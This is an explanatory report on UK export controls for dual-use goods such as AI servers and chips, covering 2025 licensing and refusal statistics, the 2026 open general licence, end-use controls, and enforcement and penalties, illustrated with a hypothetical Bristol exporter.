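ECJU issued 10,414 standard individual export licences in 2025. It refused 508 applications for standard individual licences of all types, including brokering and transhipment, compared with 611 in 2024. HM Government gives the refusal rate as 3.6 per cent, but this includes applications for goods that did not need a licence. Without them, the rate is about 4.6 per cent.

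The most common grounds for refusal under the Criteria were:

| Ground | Times cited in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Criterion 7: diversion | 437 |
| Criterion 5: national security | 113 |
| Criterion 1: arms embargoes | 74 |
| Criterion 4: peace and security | 45 |
| Criterion 2: repression and humanitarian law | 35 |

One refusal can cite several grounds. For instance, an application to send sensitive electronics to a trading company with links to a hostile army could fail under both Criterion 5 and Criterion 7. Officials cited 939 grounds for the 508 refusals, or nearly two each, counting the end-use controls on unlisted items. The percentages for different grounds therefore cannot be added together.

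Officials cited Criterion 7 in about 86 per cent of refusals, more than any other Criterion, although it never requires refusal. Citations of Criterion 4 rose from 6 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, and Criterion 4 was also the ground for all four revocations. Officials did not cite Criterion 8 between 2023 and 2025.

The figures combine military and dual-use goods, so they do not show why officials refuse licences for electronics. The wording of the Criteria suggests that diversion and national security matter most. Chips and computers are easy to resell, many kinds of organisation can use them, and a buyer might try to copy them. Criterion 1 matters if the destination is under an embargo, and Criterion 2 can matter if, for example, a police force with a record of arbitrary detention wants computers to analyse surveillance footage.

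An applicant can appeal against the refusal or revocation of a standard individual licence. A senior official who took no part in the original decision re-examines the case and considers any new information. Of the 91 appeals that ECJU finalised in 2025, 4 succeeded. The low success rate could mean that the original decisions were sound, or that officials are reluctant to overrule their colleagues. The median appeal took 36 days, down from 106 in 2024. HM Government attributes the fall to extra staff and the move to LITE.

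### How long decisions take

ECJU aims to complete 70 per cent of standard individual export applications within 20 working days and 99 per cent within 60. It missed both targets in 2025. It completed 53 per cent of applications on LITE within 20 days and 91 per cent within 60, compared with 51 and 72 per cent on SPIRE. ECJU has met the 60-day target only twice since introducing it in 2013.

The median processing time was 19 working days on LITE and 20 on SPIRE, or about a month, though difficult cases can take much longer. Exporters can also wait longer than the recorded time, because ECJU does not count days when it is waiting for them to supply more information, and on LITE the count starts again if they amend the application.

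HM Government says the number of applications has stayed fairly steady and blames the delays mainly on more complex cases, including those involving Russia, the Middle East and emerging technologies. Running two computer systems at once added to the work. ECJU has begun to assess some complex applications in batches of similar cases, and one advisory team is piloting an automated tool that sorts cases.

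### The Dual-Use Open General Export Licence

The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) can also save time by removing low-risk exports from the queue. On 25 June 2026 it introduced the *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)*, which combines two earlier permissions: one covering EU member states, and General Export Authorisation 001 (GEA001), covering countries such as the United States, Japan and Australia.

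The new licence added South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and British Overseas Territories. ECJU chose them after a review of past decisions showed that it had consistently approved exports there. It expects the change to save more than 500 individual applications a year. South Korea belongs to all four main multilateral regimes, as Squire Patton Boggs point out, but the other three countries belong to none, so the choice rests on Britain's own assessment of the risk.

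The text of the licence authorises exports from Northern Ireland under the EU Dual-Use Regulation, except to EU member states, as well as exports from Great Britain. The law firm describes it as covering exports from Great Britain only.

The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026 were due to revoke GEA001 in Great Britain on 1 December 2026. Under the proposed terms, exporters registered on that date can keep using it until 1 April 2027, according to the ECJU notice republished by Mr. Sanctions. The same deadline applies to users of the older licence for EU member states. Both groups need to register for the new licence and should check its conditions first. The EU's own version of GEA001 remains available in Northern Ireland.

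The new licence covers most of Annex I, but not the sensitive items in Annex IIg to the Assimilated Dual-Use Regulation or, for Northern Ireland, the equivalent EU list. Further exclusions for the new destinations include some protective equipment and body armour, as Baker McKenzie note, along with software for controlling "intrusion software" and equipment for defeating encryption. ECJU announced an expansion of its military and dual-use open general licences on 14 October 2026, so exporters should check the latest version rather than the June text.

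### Exporting the AI server

The Bristol company can probably export its AI server, which falls under entry 4A507, to Singapore under the June licence. Neither 4A507 nor the advanced-chip entry, 3A501.a.16, is among the exclusions for Singapore, and the UK government's December 2025 consolidated list does not mark either as an Annex IIg item. The company should still check the current Annex IIg and any other entry that applies to the server.

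The company must register before the first shipment, enter the licence reference on the customs declaration and keep records for at least four years from the end of the calendar year. It cannot use the licence to send the server to a customs free zone. It also cannot use the licence if it has grounds to suspect a prohibited weapons-related or military use, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and satisfied itself that there is none.

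The company also cannot use this licence if it knows that the buyer will forward the server unchanged to Malaysia, which is not on the list of destinations, unless another valid licence covers the journey there. This condition matters for a trading centre like Singapore, but it depends on what the exporter knows, so a buyer who conceals its plans could still obtain the server.

For a direct sale to a data centre in Malaysia, the company would need a standard individual licence unless another open licence covered the sale. ECJU would want to know who runs the data centre and what the server is for. Under Criterion 7, officials could ask whether the operator might re-export the server or rent its computing power to an undesirable customer, since the Criterion covers misuse by "another party" as well as by the buyer. Renting out a server that stays in Manchester does not need a licence under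 4A507, but officials can consider remote customers when the hardware is going abroad. If they approve the sale, the licence will cover only the stated quantity and recipient, and the company will need a new licence to supply a second data centre.

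## Licences for unlisted items, and enforcement

A chip with a Total Processing Performance of 5,600 is below the threshold for advanced chips, so an exporter can usually ship it without a licence if no other entry covers it. End-use controls, also called catch-all controls, may still require a licence if the chip could contribute to a weapons programme, or if the buyer works for the army or police of certain countries. These controls exist because even an ordinary processor can run simulations used to design missiles.

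### What triggers each control

Each control depends on what the exporter knows, suspects or has been told by the government. In the table, "told" means that the Secretary of State, in practice through ECJU, has informed the exporter of the concern. Article 4 is in the Assimilated Dual-Use Regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), and the other articles are in *The Export Control Order 2008*.

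| Provision | Trigger | Items and activities | Destination or user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4(1) | Told of a possible WMD use | Exports of unlisted dual-use items | Any country |
| Article 6 | Grounds to suspect a WMD use | Exports and electronic transfers of unlisted dual-use items | Any country |
| Article 10 | Told or aware of a WMD use | Transfers of software or technology inside the UK | Use outside the UK |
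| Article 11 | Told or aware of a WMD use | Transfers of software or technology by UK persons who are abroad | Other countries, or the UK if the use may be abroad |
| Article 12 | Told or aware of a WMD use | Non-electronic transfers of software or technology, including speech | Any country |
| Article 19 | Told or aware of a WMD use | Technical assistance, including arranging for someone else to give it | Any country |
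| Article 4(2) | Told of a possible military end use | Exports of unlisted dual-use items | Countries under an arms embargo |
| Article 4(3) | Told that the items may become parts for illegally exported British military goods | Exports of unlisted dual-use items | Any country |
| Article 12A | Told of possible use by certain forces or their agents | Exports and electronic transfers of unlisted dual-use items | Forces of embargoed countries, and anyone acting for them |

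Article 4 also requires exporters who have heard nothing from the government to notify the Secretary of State if they are aware that an item is intended for one of the uses in the article. The Secretary of State then decides whether they need a licence.

The WMD controls cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that can deliver them. They apply to every stage from development to storage, and also to detection, so they can cover an instrument that identifies nerve agents.

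Article 6 applies even if the exporter only suspects WMD use, but the exporter can still go ahead without a licence after making all reasonable enquiries and concluding that there will be no such use. The UK government's *end use controls applying to wmd related items including technical help* is more cautious and tells exporters to research everyone involved in the deal, keep records, apply for a licence and wait for ECJU's assessment. Exporters cannot use an open general licence when these controls apply.

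Articles 10, 11, 12 and 19 cover help that never passes through customs. A lecturer who knows that a visitor will use some software in a foreign missile programme needs a licence to hand it over, even if the handover takes place in London. Articles 10 to 12 exempt software and technology in the public domain, but not basic scientific research. The University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls* therefore warns staff that any item, software or technology can require a licence if those involved know or suspect a WMD use.

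### Military end use and the 2022 change

Article 4(2) defines military end use narrowly: building the item into military equipment; using it as production, test or analytical equipment for military equipment; or using an unfinished product in a factory that makes military equipment. An army's use of ordinary computers to plan its supply lines would probably fall outside all three.

*The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022) closed much of this gap on 19 May 2022 by adding Article 12A. The article covers any use by the military, paramilitary, police, security or intelligence services of an embargoed country. It also covers anyone who buys, researches, develops, produces or uses dual-use items on their behalf or at their direction. On its wording, Article 12A depends on who the user is, so it could apply to a shipment to Singapore if the recipient there was buying for an embargoed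 country's army. Article 4(2), by contrast, applies only if the purchasing country or the destination is under an embargo.

Article 12A has exceptions for medical goods that benefit civilians, for public-domain software and technology, and for consumer products that anyone can buy from a retailer's stock and install without much help from the supplier. A gaming graphics card might qualify as a consumer product, but an accelerator sold only to data centres probably would not. Articles 4 and 6 have no consumer exception.

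The wider control applies only if the government has informed the exporter. WorldECR (2021) quoted the trade minister's statement of December 2021, which presented the consumer and medical exemptions as a way to limit the effect on legitimate trade. The notice requirement also gives exporters some certainty, because they do not have to work out which customers serve a foreign army. Its weakness is that officials must first find out about the sale. An exporter who knows that a foreign army will use a product, but in a way that Article 4 does not cover, has no duty under Article 12A to report it. The guidance in *UK strategic export controls* goes further than the legislation by telling exporters to apply for a licence if they have concerns about the end use or end user.

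The 2022 Order also added China, Hong Kong and Macau to Part 2 of Schedule 4 as separate entries, so each counts as an "embargoed destination" for both military end-use controls. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2022/17* (2022) confirms that the existing partial arms embargo on China kept the same scope. The Order did not create a general ban on trade, so a British company can still sell unlisted chips to a civilian buyer in Hong Kong without a licence, unless another control or sanction applies. The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026 amend Schedule 4, so exporters should check the current country list.

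In Northern Ireland, Article 4 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation replaces its British counterpart, and Article 5 adds an end-use control on cyber-surveillance items. Articles 6 and 12A of the 2008 Order do not apply to exports from Northern Ireland to the EU.

### An unlisted processor for a research institute

Suppose the Bristol company receives an order for 200 of its 5,600-TPP processors from a research institute in China. The institute says it studies fluid dynamics, but its website mentions a joint laboratory with the Chinese navy.

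The company first confirms that no entry in Annex I or Schedule 3 covers the processor. It then considers whether the processor might be used for WMD. If the institute has also published work on ballistic missiles, the company probably has grounds for suspicion under Article 6, and must make enquiries before it can ship without a licence.

Under Article 4(2), the company must notify the government if it learns that the navy will install the processors in a warship's radar, because this would build them into military equipment. It is less clear whether the company must notify if the navy will use them to model the flow of water around a new submarine. The company could argue that a general-purpose computer is not "analytical equipment", but notifying would be safer.

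The joint laboratory does not prove that the institute is buying on the navy's behalf. A naval contract for the research would be much stronger evidence. The company does not have to settle the question, because it needs a licence under Article 12A only if the government tells it that the navy, or someone acting for the navy, is or may be the intended user.

The company can ask ECJU's End-User Advisory Service whether officials have WMD or military concerns about the institute. If they do, the service sends a "Concerns" letter recommending that the company apply for a licence. ECJU then assesses the application against the Criteria and may refuse it.

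If the company sends the processors to the port without asking, HMRC can detain them when an officer has reason to believe that the Secretary of State might inform the company of a WMD or military concern. Officials can therefore impose the licence requirement when the goods are already at the port.

### How often officials use the controls

In 2025, officials cited the military end-use control in 194 refusals, down from 447 in 2023 and 296 in 2024, and the WMD control in 34. According to HM Government, the military figure includes only refusals under the 2022 provisions. Refusals under the older Article 4(2) are counted under Criterion 1, along with other refusals based on arms embargoes, so the total for military end use is higher than 194.

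The advisory service is much larger. In 2025 it completed 9,827 enquiries and sent 1,085 letters of concern, about one for every nine enquiries. It sent 905 letters in 2024 and 1,358 in 2023. Some exporters presumably abandon a sale after receiving a letter, so the number of refusals understates the effect of the controls. The service has no published target for how quickly it replies, which matters to companies with customers waiting.

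### The government's review

ECJU led internal reviews in 2023 and 2024 of the military end-use control and of how well the system kept up with emerging technologies. The government merged the two reviews and concluded them in summer 2025. The National Security Council agreed the finding that the system is "agile and effective" at managing the risks of emerging technologies.

There is a fairly good case for calling the controls "agile", because officials can stop a sale of a new kind of chip by informing the exporter, without waiting for ministers to amend Annex I. Whether they are "effective" is harder to judge, because the government reviewed its own system and included no estimate in its published conclusions of how many harmful exports the controls prevented or missed.

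The same conclusions suggest that exporters have struggled with the rules, and recommend more guidance for the businesses most affected by the 2022 control. HM Government separately describes that control as one of the more complex licensing rules. ECJU has since begun meeting affected companies and research organisations. Some of the difficulty comes from differences between the guidance and the law. The UK government's *military end use controls*, for example, says that exporters who suspect a WMD use must notify ECJU, whereas Article 6 lets them proceed if they are satisfied after making reasonable enquiries. A cautious university could therefore apply for licences it does not need, and slow licensing decisions add to the burden on exporters.

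### Sanctions end-use controls

The sanctions end-use controls of May 2026 belong to sanctions law, so an exporter who has cleared a sale under Articles 4, 6 and 12A still has to check them separately.

Since 27 April 2026, the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation has licensed sanctioned goods that are not otherwise subject to export controls, according to *NTE 2026/12* (2026) from the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU). ECJU still licenses export-controlled goods, even if the destination is under sanctions.

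In early 2025 the government told exporters that China, Hong Kong and Macau were higher-risk destinations for diversion to Russia. Its Common High Priority List identifies the products most important to Russia's war effort. A sale by the Bristol company to a civilian distributor in Hong Kong could therefore raise a sanctions problem even if the distributor has no connection with the Chinese military.

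### Offences and maximum penalties

The Customs and Excise Management Act 1979 (the 1979 Act) contains the offences for most illegal exports of goods, while the 2008 Order contains those for electronic transfers, technical assistance and brokering, as well as several offences specific to licensing.

| Conduct | Legislation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting goods without a required licence, even unknowingly | 1979 Act | A fine of £1,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater |
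| Transferring listed software or technology electronically without a licence, even unknowingly | 2008 Order | A fine of £1,000 |
| Breaching a WMD control after being told, being aware or having grounds for suspicion | 2008 Order | Two years in prison |
| Breaching Article 12A after being told | 2008 Order | Two years in prison |
| Failing to notify the government of a known use under Article 4 | 2008 Order | Two years in prison |
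| Making a false statement in a licence application, knowingly or recklessly | 2008 Order | Two years in prison, and the licence is void |
| Breaking a licence condition | 2008 Order | Two years in prison |
| Knowingly taking part in a breach with intent to evade a control | 1979 Act for goods, 2008 Order for other activities | Ten years in prison |

Courts can impose a fine instead of, or as well as, a prison sentence. The first two offences in the table are strict liability, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the exporter knew about the control. A company that honestly misclassifies an AI server and ships it without a licence commits one of these offences. Prosecutors can obtain a ten-year sentence only if they prove that the exporter knew about the control and intended to evade it.

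The fine for unknowingly exporting without a licence can be much higher for goods than for technology. A company that exports a £1 million machine this way could be fined £3 million, but if it emailed the machine's equally valuable design files by the same mistake, the maximum fine would be £1,000.

### Inspections and voluntary disclosure

ECJU inspects companies that use open licences, and some that hold individual licences for electronic transfers or brokering. At any reasonable hour, authorised inspectors can enter the premises where a company keeps its compulsory records, and can copy the records. Inspectors carried out 383 checks in 2025, up from 270 in 2024.

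Inspectors found significant errors, such as shipping to a country that the licence did not cover, in 24 per cent of first inspections, 18 per cent of routine ones and 8 per cent of return visits. The lower rate on return visits is encouraging, because ECJU revisits companies that have previously failed. The rates do not describe exporters in general, because inspectors visit licence holders and choose sites based partly on risk and intelligence. They are unlikely to inspect a company that has never applied for a licence.

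ECJU sent 66 warning letters after inspections in 2025 and suspended the licences of two exporters for repeated breaches. It reports every finding of non-compliance to HMRC.

Exporters can also report their own mistakes to HMRC, which received 267 voluntary disclosures in 2025. It sent 212 warning letters in response to disclosures and closed 95 cases without further action. The two figures add up to more than the number of disclosures received, probably because some cases began in earlier years.

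For more serious breaches, HMRC may offer a compound settlement, in which the exporter pays a sum and HMRC does not refer the case to prosecutors. HMRC makes an offer only after assessing the case as suitable for referral. If the exporter declines, HMRC refers the case to prosecutors, who decide whether there is enough evidence and whether a prosecution is in the public interest.

HMRC issued four settlements in 2025, totalling £4,294,409.64, for unlicensed exports of military or dual-use goods. All four followed voluntary disclosures, although most companies that come forward receive only a letter. The average settlement was about £1.07 million, compared with about £360,000 for the 14 offers in 2024. With so few cases, one large settlement could account for the increase.

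### Seizures and prosecutions

HMRC recorded 172 seizures of strategic goods in 2025, down from 233 in 2024 and 266 in 2023. Officials also stopped unlisted items from leaving the country in 77 end-use cases. Prosecutors decided to bring charges in two cases during the year. Ten criminal investigations were under way, including four awaiting trial.

There were no convictions in 2025. HM Government lists only two between 2021 and 2025, both of companies for the strict-liability offence in the 1979 Act. EDM Limited received an £80,000 penalty in 2024 for exporting military training equipment to Qatar. VWR International paid £660 plus costs in 2022 for sending four kilograms of a controlled chemical to Pakistan. A prison sentence reported in February 2026 is too recent to be included in these figures.

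HMRC deals with most disclosed breaches through letters and some serious ones through settlements, and criminal cases can take years to reach a verdict. The low number of convictions therefore does not show that exporters rarely break the law, but it does suggest that a company making an honest mistake is much more likely to receive a warning than a criminal record.

The fall in seizures is also hard to interpret. Exporters may have become more careful, officers may have checked fewer shipments, or smugglers may have become better at hiding goods. The government does not publish the number of shipments checked alongside the seizures, so there is no way to calculate how often a check finds a breach. ECJU and HMRC are exploring a system that would give better information on how exporters use their licences. Even complete data on licence use would leave out companies that export controlled goods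 without ever applying for a licence.
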